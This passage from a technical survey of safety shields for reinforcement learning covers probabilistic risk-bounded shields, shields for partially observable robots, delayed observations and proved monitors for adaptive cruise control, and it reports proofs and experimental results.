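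The optimistic shield allows the fatal action in both s₁ and s₂, because the risk incurred in each state is 0.5 × (1 − 0) = 0.5, exactly the limit. The reckless agent's total risk is then 1, twice the bound. The pessimistic shield blocks the fatal action in both states, which makes the total risk 0 but leaves the whole allowance unused. Heck and colleagues prove in general that the optimistic shield is strongly permissive and weakly safe, and that the pessimistic shield is strongly safe and weakly permissive. When the bound is 0, both are the same as the classical shield, which always restricts the agent to the safest actions.

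### Saturated shields

A saturated shield is strongly safe, and allowing any additional policy would break that guarantee. The five-state problem has such a shield for every p from 0 to 1, which allows the fatal action with probability at most p in s₁ and at most 1 − p in s₂. With p = 1, the agent can do anything in s₁ but must act safely in s₂. With p = 0.3, it may take the fatal action with probability up to 0.3 in s₁ and up to 0.7 in s₂.

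None of these shields is more permissive than another, because each allows policies that the others block. Absolute safety always has a single best shield, but here the designer has to choose among infinitely many. Heck and colleagues prove that the optimistic shield allows everything that at least one saturated shield allows, which explains why it is unsafe. The pessimistic shield allows only what every saturated shield allows.

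Their solution is to build the shield around the choices a particular agent wants to make. The offline version starts with the classical shield and a log of the agent's past behavior, which lists the choices it proposed and the history before each one. A program then goes through the log:

1. It adds the next logged choice to the shield, along with the earlier choices that lead to it.
2. It calculates the highest total risk of any policy that the enlarged shield would allow.
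3. If this risk is within the bound, it keeps the addition. Otherwise, it discards it.

Suppose the reckless agent's log lists the fatal action in s₁ and then the fatal action in s₂. Adding the first raises the worst-case risk from 0 to 0.5, so the program keeps it. Adding the second would raise the risk to 1, so the program discards it. If the log were in the opposite order, the shield would allow the fatal action only in s₂. In general, the shield therefore depends on the order of the log, and choices of little use to the agent can use up the allowed risk before the program reaches more valuable ones.

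The online version starts with the classical shield and no log. It records what the agent proposes during each episode and runs the same procedure when the episode ends. It therefore blocks a risky choice the first time the agent proposes it, but may allow that choice from the next episode on.

Updating the shield immediately would save the agent from waiting for the next episode, but it can break the guarantee even though every individual shield is safe. If a run reaches s₁, the reckless agent proposes the fatal action, the program calculates that adding it keeps the worst-case risk at 0.5, and the updated shield allows it. If the run reaches s₂ instead, the program starts from the classical shield, makes the same calculation and allows the fatal action there, so the agent ends up in the bad state either way. Updating between episodes avoids this because the shield is fixed before the random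 move to s₁ or s₂.

The bound applies to each episode separately. With a bound of 0.05, an agent that trains for 1,000 episodes could still reach a bad state about 50 times.

### Shields without memory

Saturated shields are large because they depend on the whole history. Heck and colleagues also construct memoryless shields, which depend only on the current state and the proposed choice. These need less storage and learn faster from a log, since an action permitted in a state is permitted however the agent got there. They are also strongly safe, because the program still checks the worst-case risk after each addition. But a robot might take the same risk every time it passes a slippery cell, so a memoryless shield may have to forbid a risk that would be acceptable once.

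Many memoryless shields in current use have no such guarantee. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes one that allows an action if the agent can still keep the risk over the next h steps at or below θ. Since this shield ignores risks already taken, a run can reach a state where no action meets this condition. In that state, the shield allows the safest action and any others whose risk is at most κ higher.

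### Experiments

Heck and colleagues compared the shields on four models. The smallest is a corridor of 5 × 3 cells, some of them slippery, with a pit to avoid. In the battery model, which has 797 states, the agent has to serve as many requests as possible before the battery runs out. In the other two, which have 1,859 and about 87,000 states, a drone makes deliveries among obstacles and through a zone where it may crash into other drones.

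They tested a greedy agent that ignores safety, a timid one trained to prefer safe choices, and one that picks actions at random. They ran each model with three risk bounds and 50-step episodes. The table gives the total risk for the greedy agent, followed by the share of choices the shield allowed. The classical shield kept the risk at 0, so the table lists only the share it allowed. The additive δ-shield from the previous section serves as a comparison.

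| Model | Risk bound | Risk without a shield | Classical shield | Additive δ-shield | Online shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 0.1 | 0.125 | 2.0% | 0.000, 2.0% | 0.100, 20.4% |
| Battery | 0.01 | 0.479 | 77.1% | 0.479, 100% | 0.010, 79.0% |
| Small drone model | 0.05 | 0.240 | 20.7% | 0.001, 21.1% | 0.049, 25.4% |
| Small drone model | 0.2 | 0.240 | 20.7% | 0.240, 100% | 0.160, 53.8% |
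| Large drone model | 0.05 | 0.912 | 16.0% | 0.000, 16.0% | 0.050, 24.7% |
| Large drone model | 0.2 | 0.912 | 16.0% | 0.139, 91.5% | 0.197, 73.3% |

In the battery model, the additive δ-shield blocked nothing and left the risk at 0.479, almost 48 times the bound. In other cases it was as strict as the classical shield. The online shield stayed within the bound and used most of it. In the large drone model with a bound of 0.05, it allowed about 50% more choices than the classical shield. The offline shield, built from a log of a million steps, was only slightly more permissive.

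The last row is an exception, since the additive δ-shield happened to stay within the bound while allowing more choices than the online shield. A designer could not have relied on this, because the same type of shield exceeded the same bound in the small drone model.

The optimistic and pessimistic shields did poorly. With the random agent in the large drone model, the optimistic shield left a risk of 0.785, well above the bound of 0.01, probably because the incurred risk weights each choice by the probability of the run so far. A random agent spreads its risk over a huge number of runs, each so improbable that its incurred risk stays close to zero. The incurred safety stays small for the same reason, so the pessimistic shield rarely relaxes, and in these tests it was about as strict as the classical one.

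The online shield also did poorly with the random agent. In the small drone model, even with a bound of 0.2, it allowed no more of the agent's choices than the classical shield, which allowed 72.2%. An agent that acts at random seldom repeats a history, so permissions from one episode are of little use in the next. The memoryless shield does not have this problem, and it allowed 81.2%. It also did best in the battery model, but in the corridor with a bound of 0.1 it allowed the greedy agent only 2.0% of its choices, no more than the classical shield.

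Each of the four models has a policy with no risk, so the experiments don't show how the shields perform when some risk is unavoidable, as it often is in PAC-MAN.

Remembering earlier risks added moderate computational overhead here, though the prospect of that overhead had deterred Könighofer and colleagues. With the greedy agent, the online shield handled 700 to 1,800 choices per second, including simulation time, compared with 2,200 to 2,900 for the classical shield. It needed up to 432 megabytes of extra memory, while the classical shield never needed more than 11. Long episodes are more of a problem because the online shield has to store and search longer histories. In the small drone model, its speed fell from 2,200 choices per second with 10-step episodes to 300 with 200-step episodes.

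### A risk allowance as part of the state

The impossibility theorem concerns shields that see only the history and the current proposal. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gets around it by making the agent commit itself in advance. Each state s comes with an allowance q, the highest probability of reaching a bad state that the agent may still incur. At the start, q equals the risk bound. At every step, the agent chooses an action and also assigns an allowance α(s′) to each possible next state s′. The shield enforces two conditions:

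- The average of the new allowances, weighted by the probabilities of the next states, is at most q.
- No state receives an allowance below β(s′), the lowest risk that the agent can achieve from there.

In the five-state problem, the agent starts with an allowance of 0.5 and must divide it between s₁ and s₂ so that 0.5 α(s₁) + 0.5 α(s₂) ≤ 0.5. It could assign 1 to s₁ and 0 to s₂. It may then take the fatal action in s₁ but must take the safe one in s₂. It could also assign 0.3 and 0.7, which permits the fatal action with probability up to 0.3 in s₁ and 0.7 in s₂. Both assignments have the form p and 1 − p, like the limits of the saturated shields, but here the agent chooses p. The reckless agent cannot assign 1 to both states, and it must choose before it knows which one it will reach.

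The safety proof is by induction on the number of steps. The claim is that from any state with allowance q, the risk within the next n steps is at most q. It holds for n = 0 because a bad state always needs an allowance of 1, since β is 1 there, and any other state has zero risk within 0 steps. If the claim holds for n, the risk from each possible next state within n steps is at most that state's allowance. The risk within n + 1 steps is the average of these risks, and the average allowance is at most q, so the claim also holds for n + 1. It therefore holds for runs of any length. The bound covers the whole run rather than a window that moves forward with the agent, and earlier risks still count because they have already reduced the allowance.

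With exact values of β, the best policy under this shield also earns as much reward as the best policy that respects the risk bound. In practice, a program can only approximate β, and an estimate below the true minimum could let the agent enter a state with an allowance that no policy can keep to. The usual method approaches the true value from below, so the experiments used a variant that also provides an upper bound on β. The reward still approaches the optimum as this upper bound improves, provided some policy keeps the risk strictly below its bound.

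*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* extends the method to uncertain transition probabilities and to safety rules written in LTL. Under mild assumptions, its shield admits every safe policy and no unsafe ones. This is consistent with the theorem because the agent again has to declare how it divides its risk allowance, which gives the shield some information about the branches it cannot observe.

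The allowance method assumes a finite model with known transition probabilities, at least for the part that affects safety. The agent also has to learn how to divide its allowance. In the implementation, a neural network proposes a preferred action, an alternative action and the allowances. If the preferred action would exceed the allowance and the alternative would not, the shield chooses randomly between them, giving the preferred action the highest probability that keeps the mix within the allowance.

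The experiments used six environments with 81 to about 100,000 states. In one, the agent manages a data buffer and may exceed its quota of fast transfers with probability at most 0.001. In others, it collects rewards on a grid with bombs or crosses a field of lava, with bounds of 0.05 and 0.01. PPO with the shield stayed within the bound throughout training and testing in every environment, and in the four grid worlds it reached or came close to the maximum reward. It learned somewhat more slowly than PPO without a shield, and much more slowly in the lava worlds, where the unshielded agent walked straight across the lava while the shielded one had to find the bridge or a way around.

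The shielded agent also collected far more reward than agents trained with PPO-Lagrangian, which adjusts a penalty during training, and constrained policy optimization (CPO), which restricts each update of the policy. Both seemed to learn to respect the bounds, but they gave up reward to do so. When the bounds were relaxed to 0.5, CPO found the optimal policy in the two simplest tasks, though much more slowly than the shielded agent. The comparison favors the shield because it had the transition probabilities from the start, while the other two methods had to learn from experience what was dangerous.

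*ProSh* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) does not assume a known model and replaces β with a learned estimate. Its bound limits the expected total cost instead of the probability of a bad state, and the guarantee loosens as the estimate becomes less accurate. The proof that the shield preserves the best achievable reward covers only deterministic environments.

### Comparison with permissive policies

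A permissive policy is an older way to leave an agent some freedom within a risk bound. It assigns a set of actions to each state so that any policy choosing only from these sets meets the bound. Heck and colleagues note that for agents that don't randomize, this is essentially the same as a memoryless pre-shield. Research on permissive policies usually searches for the one with the highest overall permissiveness score, which is an NP-hard problem, whereas the shields of Heck and colleagues start from the actions a given agent would choose.

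In the five-state problem, a permissive policy can allow both actions in s₁ and only the safe one in s₂, or the reverse. It cannot let the agent take the fatal action with probability 0.3 in s₁ and 0.7 in s₂, because allowing the fatal action in both states would also admit the reckless agent. An agent with an allowance can use these probabilities, and it can divide the allowance differently in the next episode. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* accordingly describes an earlier shield of the permissive-policy type as sound but overly conservative. But a permissive policy is an action mask, so it works with any learner that accepts masks.

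## Robots with limited sensors: shielding under partial observability

Most of the shields described so far require the exact state of the system. A robot often can't determine it, because its camera has limited range or its position sensor is noisy. The standard model is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). It extends an MDP with a set of observations and, for each state s, the probability O(z | s) of each observation z. After every step, the agent receives an observation instead of the state.

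Several states can produce the same observation, so the agent also has to use its history of actions and observations. From this history it can calculate a belief, which is a probability distribution over the states. The belief support is the set of states with positive probability, in other words all the states the agent might be in. If the support is B, and the agent takes action a and then observes z, the new support is

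B′ = {s′ : O(z | s′) > 0 and P(s′ | s, a) > 0 for some s in B},

where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. The new support contains every state that the action could have led to and that the observation does not rule out. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, built shields for reinforcement learning agents on this set.

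### A robot in one of two cells

Suppose a robot moves left or right, one cell at a time, in a long corridor with a pit in cell 6. The floor of cell 3 is painted, and the robot's only sensor reports whether the floor beneath it is painted. At the start, the robot may be in cell 4 or cell 5.

Moving right is safe from cell 4 and fatal from cell 5, so the shield blocks it. Moving left is safe from both cells and takes the robot to cell 3 or cell 4. If the sensor then reports paint, the robot is in cell 3. Otherwise it is in cell 4, and the shield now allows it to move right because cell 5 is no longer possible. The probabilities make no difference, so the shield would have blocked moving right at the start even if the robot had only a one-in-a-million chance of being in cell 5.

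The shield must consider all the states the robot might be in together, because each can be safe by itself even when no single action is safe in all of them. Suppose there is a second pit in cell 1, the robot cannot stand still, and it may be in cell 2 or cell 5. It could escape from either cell if it knew its position, but without that knowledge it has no safe move, because moving left is fatal from cell 2 and moving right is fatal from cell 5. The shield therefore has to keep the robot from ever becoming uncertain in this way.

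### Winning regions over belief supports

The winning region is a set of game states in the water tank example, but a set of belief supports under partial observability. The shield allows an action if, whatever the robot observes next, the resulting belief support is also in the winning region.

Carr and colleagues use reach-avoid specifications, which require the agent to reach a set of bad states with probability 0 and a set of goal states with probability 1. The second requirement keeps the agent out of dead ends, such as a harmless room without an exit. The shield cannot make the agent go to a goal state, but a fair agent will get there with probability 1, though there is no upper limit on how long it may take. An agent is fair if it takes every allowed action infinitely often in any situation that recurs infinitely often. Giving each allowed action some positive probability is enough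 to make it fair.

Computing the winning region is difficult because a POMDP with n states can have up to 2ⁿ − 1 belief supports. Deciding whether a winning policy exists is EXPTIME-complete, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve every case. Finding the policy with the highest expected reward is undecidable in general.

Many practical problems, however, have simple solutions. Chatterjee, Chmelík and Davies (2015), in *A Symbolic SAT-based Algorithm for Almost-sure Reachability with Small Strategies in POMDPs*, first look for a policy that depends only on the current observation. This smaller problem is NP-complete, and they translate it into a logical formula for a SAT solver, a program that searches for true-or-false values that satisfy the formula. Some variables represent the actions the policy takes after each observation, and others represent the states it can reach. The constraints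 rule out bad states and require a path to the goal from every state the policy can reach.

*Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (Junges, Jansen and Seshia, 2020) extends this search to find large winning regions. It explains the method with a small maze in which three corridors lead south from a horizontal passage. The middle corridor ends at the goal and the outer two end in bad states. Halfway down, all three corridors look the same. A robot that may be halfway down either outer corridor has to go north first, but once it is in the middle corridor it has to go south. No policy that uses only the current observation can do both.

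However, the solver can find such a policy for a robot that starts at one of the two ends of the passage. The method adds this policy to the problem as a shortcut, a new action that means "follow the known policy from here". The robot in the outer corridors now has a simple policy of going north and taking the shortcut. The program repeats this until it finds no new winning supports.

The region the method finds may be smaller than the largest possible one, which makes the shield stricter but no less safe. In the benchmarks of Junges and colleagues, the method appeared to find the largest region. They also tried to analyze all belief supports with a standard model checker, which finished on only three of twelve models within 15 minutes and 6 gigabytes of memory, whereas their own method finished on all twelve.

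### Which parts of the model have to be right

The belief-support update and the reach-avoid specification both depend only on which probabilities are positive. If a door opens with probability p at each attempt, a robot that keeps trying will get through with probability 1 whether p is 0.5 or 0.001, though it needs 2 attempts on average in the first case and 1,000 in the second. Carr and colleagues therefore need only the transition graph, which lists the possible transitions without their probabilities. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding for POMDPs*, an earlier version of their paper, argues that engineers often know whether a transition exists even when they can only guess its probability.

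For a shield that only avoids bad states, the graph may contain extra transitions but must include every transition that can really happen, as with the water tank's model. For a reach-avoid shield, the graph has to match the real system exactly, because an extra transition can invalidate the guarantee of reaching the goal. For example, if the model contains a door that never opens in reality, the shield may let the robot enter a room with no other exit.

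The theorems also assume that the model correctly lists which observations are possible in each state. For example, if a sensor might report paint in cell 4, the model has to list that observation as possible there.

### Experiments in six grid worlds

Carr and colleagues tested their shields in six environments from the earlier work by Junges and colleagues, who also counted the belief supports.

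| Environment | Task | States | Belief supports | Seconds to compute the shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | leave a maze with traps from an uncertain starting point | 37 | 1.1 × 10⁹ | 2 |
| Refuel | cross a grid without hitting an obstacle or running out of energy | 270 | 5.6 × 10¹⁴ | 6 |
| Rocks | collect valuable rocks but not dangerous ones | 331 | 3.5 × 10⁵ | 19 |
| Intercept | catch a robot before it leaves the grid | 4,705 | 6.4 × 10¹⁰ | 116 |
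| Evade | reach a door before a faster robot catches the agent | 4,232 | 1.1 × 10⁸ | 142 |
| Avoid | reach the far corner while keeping away from patrols | 5,976 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 167 |

Obstacle has far fewer states than Evade but more belief supports. It has only 4 different observations, compared with 2,202 in Evade, so many of its cells look alike.

The researchers trained agents with five deep learning algorithms, including deep Q-learning, PPO and REINFORCE. REINFORCE is a simple method that adjusts action probabilities after complete episodes. The shield masked unsafe actions before the agent chose. The next table gives the number of violations for REINFORCE, averaged over the six environments. Training lasted 5,000 episodes, and each could contain at most one violation.

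| Shield | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Always on | 0 | 0 |
| Switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Switched off gradually | 27 | 5 |

Without a shield, the agent violated the specification in 63% of its training episodes.

The shielded agents also tended to learn faster, because frequent crashes make a hard-to-reach reward even harder to reach. In the Obstacle maze, an agent that moved at random crashed after about 12 steps without a shield and reached the exit after about 47 steps with one. In Avoid, the unshielded REINFORCE agent learned to hide in a corner where the patrols couldn't reach it, which earned about −100 per episode, while the best policy earns 991.

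The benefit was much smaller in Evade. An agent moving at random reached the door in about 1% of episodes without the shield and 8% with it, and training with the shield improved the final result only slightly. The shield rarely restricts the agent there, and the collisions it prevents are very unlikely anyway. In Refuel, the shield lowered rewards when episodes were very short. The unshielded agent often reached the goal in under 13 steps by risking an empty battery, while the shielded agent had to turn back to recharge.

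### Information without restrictions

A shield for a POMDP has to track the belief support, which could help the agent even without a shield. Carr and colleagues therefore gave some agents the belief support as an extra input but no shield. These agents often learned faster than agents given only the raw observations, though the shield helped more. They were also not safe, since they still had to learn from their own violations.

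In one example from the maze, a deep Q-network received a belief support that covered cells in two columns. Moving south was a good choice in one column but could lead to a collision in the other. The network estimated the return from moving south at 784, higher than for any other direction, so the agent moved south twice, hit an obstacle and lost 1,000 points.

Carr and colleagues then gave an unshielded agent the observation, the belief support and the list of actions the shield would have allowed. A shielded agent that received only the raw observation still did far better in the maze. The shield helped there mainly by blocking actions, rather than through the information it contains.

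### Taking the shield away

A designer may want to remove the shield after training, for example because it is too cautious or because the agent is easier to verify without it. Carr and colleagues trained agents with a shield for 1,000 episodes, then either switched it off at once or applied it with a probability that gradually fell from 1 to 0.

An agent that loses its shield suddenly has never learned to avoid the actions the shield blocked. With gradual removal, it experiences a few bad outcomes while the shield still prevents most of them. Agents committed 27 violations during training with gradual removal, compared with 1,867 with sudden removal. Part of this difference arose because the gradually removed shield was still partly active. But the gap remained after training, at 5 violations compared with 502, and the gradually released agents earned about as much reward as those that kept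 their shields.

Carr and colleagues suggest removing a shield where entering a bad state is unfortunate but not critical to safety. Once the shield is removed, no proof limits the number of violations, and even five are too many if each could kill someone.

### Larger maps and unreliable sensors

Computing one shield for the whole POMDP becomes impractical as maps grow. In *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025) divide the map into parts, such as quadrants, and compute a separate shield for each. Each part also includes the cells just across its border, so its shield can check moves into neighboring parts. If the robot might be in either of two quadrants, it may take only actions that both shields allow.

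For a maze with 101 states, this reduced the computation time from 598 seconds to 55. A maze with 401 states took 1,605 seconds, while the computation for the single shield had not finished after 100,000 seconds. The paper reports a gain of two orders of magnitude in the size of the environment, but the gain in its reported state counts is smaller. Its largest model has 49,235 states, about five times as many as the largest that the single shield could handle.

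The safety theorem for the combined shield guarantees that allowed actions never lead to a bad state, but not that there is always an allowed action. In the corridor with two pits, for example, each half could have its own shield. If the robot might be in cell 2 or cell 5, the left shield would allow only moving right and the right shield only moving left, so the combined shield would allow no action. Corsi and colleagues had to remove similar dead ends when they intersected shields for changing rules.

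Unreliable sensors cause a different problem. Suppose the floor sensor in the corridor is wrong 1% of the time in every cell. Both readings are then possible everywhere, so no reading can rule out a cell. The robot could be in either of two adjacent cells, and the two possibilities stay adjacent as it moves back and forth. Whenever they are cells 4 and 5, the shield blocks moving right, even after a hundred readings that all point to cell 4.

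Scarbro and Mangal criticize the shield of Carr and colleagues for this reason, calling it sound but potentially too conservative to be usable. Their own shield, described in the section on wrong models, instead tracks a set of beliefs that fit the measured error rates, so it could eventually let the robot in the corridor move right. Its guarantee is only probabilistic, and the version with a proof works only for smaller models. A faster, sampling-based version handles larger models but lacks the same guarantee.

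### Shields for online planning

Some agents plan while they act instead of learning a policy in advance. A common algorithm for doing this in POMDPs is partially observable Monte Carlo planning (POMCP). Before each action, it simulates thousands of possible futures and picks the action with the best average result. It represents the belief as a collection of sampled states, called particles.

*Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (Sheng, Parker and Feng, 2023) compares two ways to add a shield. The first removes unsafe actions once, before the simulations begin. The second also checks every action inside the simulations. Both prevent the robot from taking actions the shield detects as unsafe, but the first can misjudge how good the safe actions are because its simulations still include later moves that the shield would block.

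In a version of Refuel with 1,081 states, averaged over ten runs, the robot without a shield entered unsafe states 192 times per run and earned −199. With either shield, it never entered an unsafe state. It earned an average of −248 when the shield checked only the next action and 934 when the shield also checked the simulations.

The shields in this example also came from dividing the map, because the computation for the whole map exceeded the one-hour limit. Sheng and colleagues note that dividing a map can make a shield stricter. In one of their grids, the only safe route from a cell to the goal leads through the neighboring room and back again. The divided computation misses this route and treats the cell as having no safe route to the goal.

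Particles weaken the guarantee because the shield can only check states that the particles include. Sheng and colleagues drew 10,000 particles at the start. If the robot is in a certain cell with probability 1 in 100,000, a sample of that size misses the cell about 90% of the time. The shield may then allow a move that would be fatal from that cell. An exact belief support would include the cell because its probability is above zero.

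*Shielding in Resource-Constrained Goal POMDPs* (2022) combines POMCP with an exact shield that keeps an agent from running out of a resource on its way to a goal. Computing this shield takes time exponential in the number of states. In *Rule-based Shielding for Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning* (2021), the shield instead blocks actions that don't fit human experts' description of how they expect the agent to behave. This method improved performance in two test environments, but its protection depends on the quality of the experts' rules.

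### Observations that arrive late

Even a perfect sensor leaves the current state uncertain if its data arrive late. In *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation*, Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues (2023) studied shields that receive each state up to δ steps late. Such a shield uses the last reported state and the agent's actions since then to determine every state the system might be in now. It allows an action only if the agent can take it and stay safe afterward, whichever of those states is the actual one.

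Suppose the gauge reading in the water tank is one second old, and the valve has been closed for some time. If the reading is 2.5 litres, the tank may now hold only 1.5, and another second without inflow could take it to 0.5, so the shield has to open the valve. If the reading were current, the shield would allow the agent to wait.

The computation can grow exponentially with the delay, because the shield has to account for every possible sequence of recent actions. Cano Córdoba and colleagues reduce the work by starting with no delay and increasing it one step at a time. If the shield can't guarantee safety from a state under a short delay, it can't under a longer one either, so that state can be discarded before the delay is increased.

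The shields were tested in CARLA, a realistic driving simulator, with a deliberately reckless driver. In one scenario, two cars approached an intersection without traffic lights, and the shield received the other car's position late. Each step lasted half a second. The shields prevented a collision in every case tested, but longer delays made them brake earlier. Longer delays also made them switch on and off more often, because the other car usually did not behave as badly as it could have.

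A simpler experiment measured how much this caution reduced performance. A robot collected treasures on a grid while a child chased it at random, and the shield had to prevent collisions. Without a delay, the robot collected 42.5 treasures in 2,000 steps and the shield intervened 91 times. With a delay of three steps, it collected 26.8 and the shield intervened 122 times.

In a second driving scenario, with pedestrians at a crosswalk, computing the shield took 0.8 seconds without a delay and 119 seconds with a delay of three steps. Because the model rounded distances and speeds, the car sometimes entered states where the shield had no safe action available. These states led to no violations in these tests, but the proof does not cover them.

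## Adaptive cruise control: proved monitors and fallback controllers

Most of the shields described so far treat time as a series of steps and the environment as a finite set of states. A car with adaptive cruise control, which adjusts its speed to keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead, fits neither assumption. Its computer may make ten decisions a second, but the car moves continuously in between, and its position and speed can take infinitely many values. This combination of discrete decisions and continuous motion makes it a hybrid system. Engineers can shield a hybrid system by dividing its states into a grid, as the next section explains, but most of the methods in this section rely on a proof that covers every position and speed.

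### A braking rule and its proof

Suppose a car is driving toward a stationary obstacle. At least once every T seconds, its controller chooses between accelerating at rate A and braking at rate B. From speed v, the car needs v²/(2B) metres to stop. If it accelerates for one period first, it covers vT + AT²/2 metres and reaches speed v + AT. Accelerating is therefore safe only if

vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B) ≤ gap.

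At 20 metres per second, with A = 2, B = 5 and T = 0.1, the left side is 2 + 0.01 + 40.8 ≈ 42.8 metres. If the car brakes at once, it stops in 40 metres. If the gap is between 40 and 42.8 metres, the car can still stop, but only if it brakes now. With one decision per second, the car would need a gap of 69.4 metres to accelerate safely.

Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, apply the same condition to a train that must stop before a point e on the track. They write the model as a hybrid program, which combines ordinary commands with differential equations:

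Ctrl = (a := −B) ∪ (?(x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B) ≤ e); a := A)

Plant = t := 0; {x′ = v, v′ = a, t′ = 1 & t ≤ T ∧ v ≥ 0}

The symbol ∪ means that either branch may run, and ? marks a test that the second branch has to pass. Plant lets the position x and the speed v change according to their differential equations for at most T seconds. The safety claim is a formula of differential dynamic logic, a logic for reasoning about hybrid programs:

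Init → [(Ctrl; Plant)*] x ≤ e.

The star means "repeat any number of times", and [α]P means that P holds after every run of α. So a train that starts in any state satisfying Init never passes e, whichever permitted branch the controller takes. Plant can stop at any moment within a period, so the claim also covers the motion between decisions.

The proof needs a loop invariant, a condition that holds at the start, implies safety and remains true after each pass through the loop. Here the invariant is x + v²/(2B) ≤ e, which means that the train could still brake to a stop before e. Braking for t seconds does not move the stopping point, because

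x + vt − Bt²/2 + (v − Bt)²/(2B) = x + v²/(2B).

Accelerating moves the train's stopping point forward, and moves it farthest if the train accelerates for the full T seconds. The test in Ctrl ensures that even then the stopping point is no farther than e. The invariant plays the same role as the winning region of the water tank, but one proof covers all positive values of A, B and T. Engineers carry out such proofs in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover that automates many steps and checks those a person supplies.

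When both branches are open, the program does not specify which one to take. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) calls such a model a control envelope. It notes that always braking would be safe, but a neural network can learn to balance braking with other goals.

### Two monitors

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (2018), Fulton and Platzer use such a proof to restrict a learner, a method they call justified speculative control. A tool called ModelPlex converts the proved formula into two runtime monitors, which are arithmetic checks that can run while the car drives.

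The controller monitor takes the current state and a proposed action. It returns true only if the verified controller could have chosen that action, so for the train it is equivalent to the braking condition. The model monitor takes the previous state, the action and the new state. It returns true only if the change is consistent with the differential equations. For example, if a car at position p with speed v accelerated at rate A for t seconds, its speed must now be v + At and its position p + vt + At²/2.

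At each step, the method does the following:

1. It evaluates the model monitor on the last step.
2. If the step fits the model, the learner must choose an action that passes the controller monitor.
3. If the step contradicts the model, the learner may choose any action.

Fulton and Platzer prove that if the environment always behaves as the model allows, any learning algorithm will reach only safe states, both during and after training. They justify the freedom in the third step by arguing that the proof no longer applies to the environment, while reinforcement learning can work without an accurate model.

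The controller monitor can also help verify a finished network. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) describes searching the invariant for states where the network's action would fail the monitor. If there are none, the network can drive without a monitor.

### The cruise-control experiment

Fulton and Platzer tested their method on two simulated cars in a single lane. The model tracks only the distance between the cars and their relative speed. The follower can accelerate toward or away from the lead car, or keep the distance constant if both cars are moving at the same speed. The test for moving closer is the braking inequality with the closing speed in place of v. The model assumes that the follower alone controls the relative acceleration, so a lead car that suddenly braked would violate this assumption.

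The agents used Q-learning on a discretized version of the problem. After training, the researchers ran each learned policy from all 12,848 starting states in which a crash was avoidable. In a second experiment, they made the model wrong by adding random jolts that changed the relative position by 2 units with 5% probability. The table shows the results after 100,000 training steps.

| Environment | Agent | Crashed | Fell too far behind | Kept a steady distance |
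|---|---|---|---|---|
| As modeled | Shielded | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| As modeled | Unshielded | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
| With jolts | Shielded | 5 | 12,359 | 484 |
| With jolts | Unshielded | 10,561 | 2,242 | 45 |

The shield prevented every crash in the modeled environment, but the shielded agent lost the lead car from 96% of the starting states. Fulton and Platzer's table shows that it fell behind more often than the unshielded agent, although they write that it did so less often. The shielded agent kept a steady distance more often than the unshielded one, but neither learned the task well.

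### After the model fails

The guarantee no longer holds in the third step, which adds jolts, because the theorem assumes an accurately modeled environment. The shielded agent crashed from five starting states, and from 41 when the researchers raised the probability of a jolt to 50%. Rewarding the agent for returning to states the model describes reduced the 41 to 34.

Fulton and Platzer attribute the crashes in the 5% experiment to the injected faults. Some jolts make a crash unavoidable. If a car is approaching an obstacle at 20 metres per second and a jolt shortens the gap from 41 to 39 metres, even full braking can't stop the car in time. But lifting the restriction can also cause a crash that the controller monitor would have prevented.

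Suppose the jolt shortens the gap from 44.5 to 42.5 metres. The car can still stop in 40, and the controller monitor would force it to brake because accelerating requires 42.8. But the model monitor has just detected a contradiction, so the learner may accelerate. If it does, the gap after 0.1 seconds is 40.5 metres, but the car needs 40.8 to stop. The controller monitor would have kept the car safe if it had stayed on and the model had been accurate from then on.

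The water tank's shield permanently stops restricting the agent after one step that doesn't fit the model, whereas justified speculative control restricts the agent again as soon as a step fits. This may not restore the guarantee, because the car may no longer satisfy the invariant. In *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, Fulton and Platzer (2019) acknowledge that none of the existing methods they discuss, including their own, gives a formal guarantee once the assumptions about the environment fail.

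### Starting with several models

Their 2019 method starts with a set of candidate models, each with its own proof and monitors. The learner may take only actions that are safe under every remaining candidate. After each step, the program discards the candidates that the observed motion contradicts.

Suppose the designer doesn't know whether a car's brakes achieve 3 or 5 metres per second squared. At first, a car travelling at 20 metres per second may accelerate only if the gap is at least 70 metres, as the weaker brakes require. If it then brakes for 0.1 seconds and slows by 0.5 metres per second instead of 0.3, the program discards the weaker model and the required gap falls to 42.8 metres. A variant of the algorithm favors safe actions whose results will rule out candidate models.

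The safety proof requires the true model to be among the candidates. Observations never contradict the true model, so it stays in the set, and any action that is safe under all the remaining candidates is also safe under the true model. The proof also requires that there is always at least one such action. If the observations contradict every candidate, the set becomes empty and the published algorithm permits any action, which is the same weakness as before.

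Fulton and Platzer produce the candidates with transformations that change a model, its controller and its proof together. One adds a noise term to the equations, and another makes a stationary obstacle move in a circle. In their cruise-control test, an unknown factor multiplied the relative acceleration and changed between episodes. Over 1,000 training episodes, the new method had no crashes and justified speculative control had 204. The new method also collected more reward. The simulation used a discretized model and monitors translated into Python by hand, so the proofs do not cover the code that ran.

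### Reading positions from a camera

Both methods assume exact positions and speeds are known. In *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2020) extract positions from images with a neural network. They trained this detector on artificial scenes made by pasting one picture of each safety-relevant object onto a background. The learner receives the whole image, so the detector doesn't need to recognize objects that affect only the reward.

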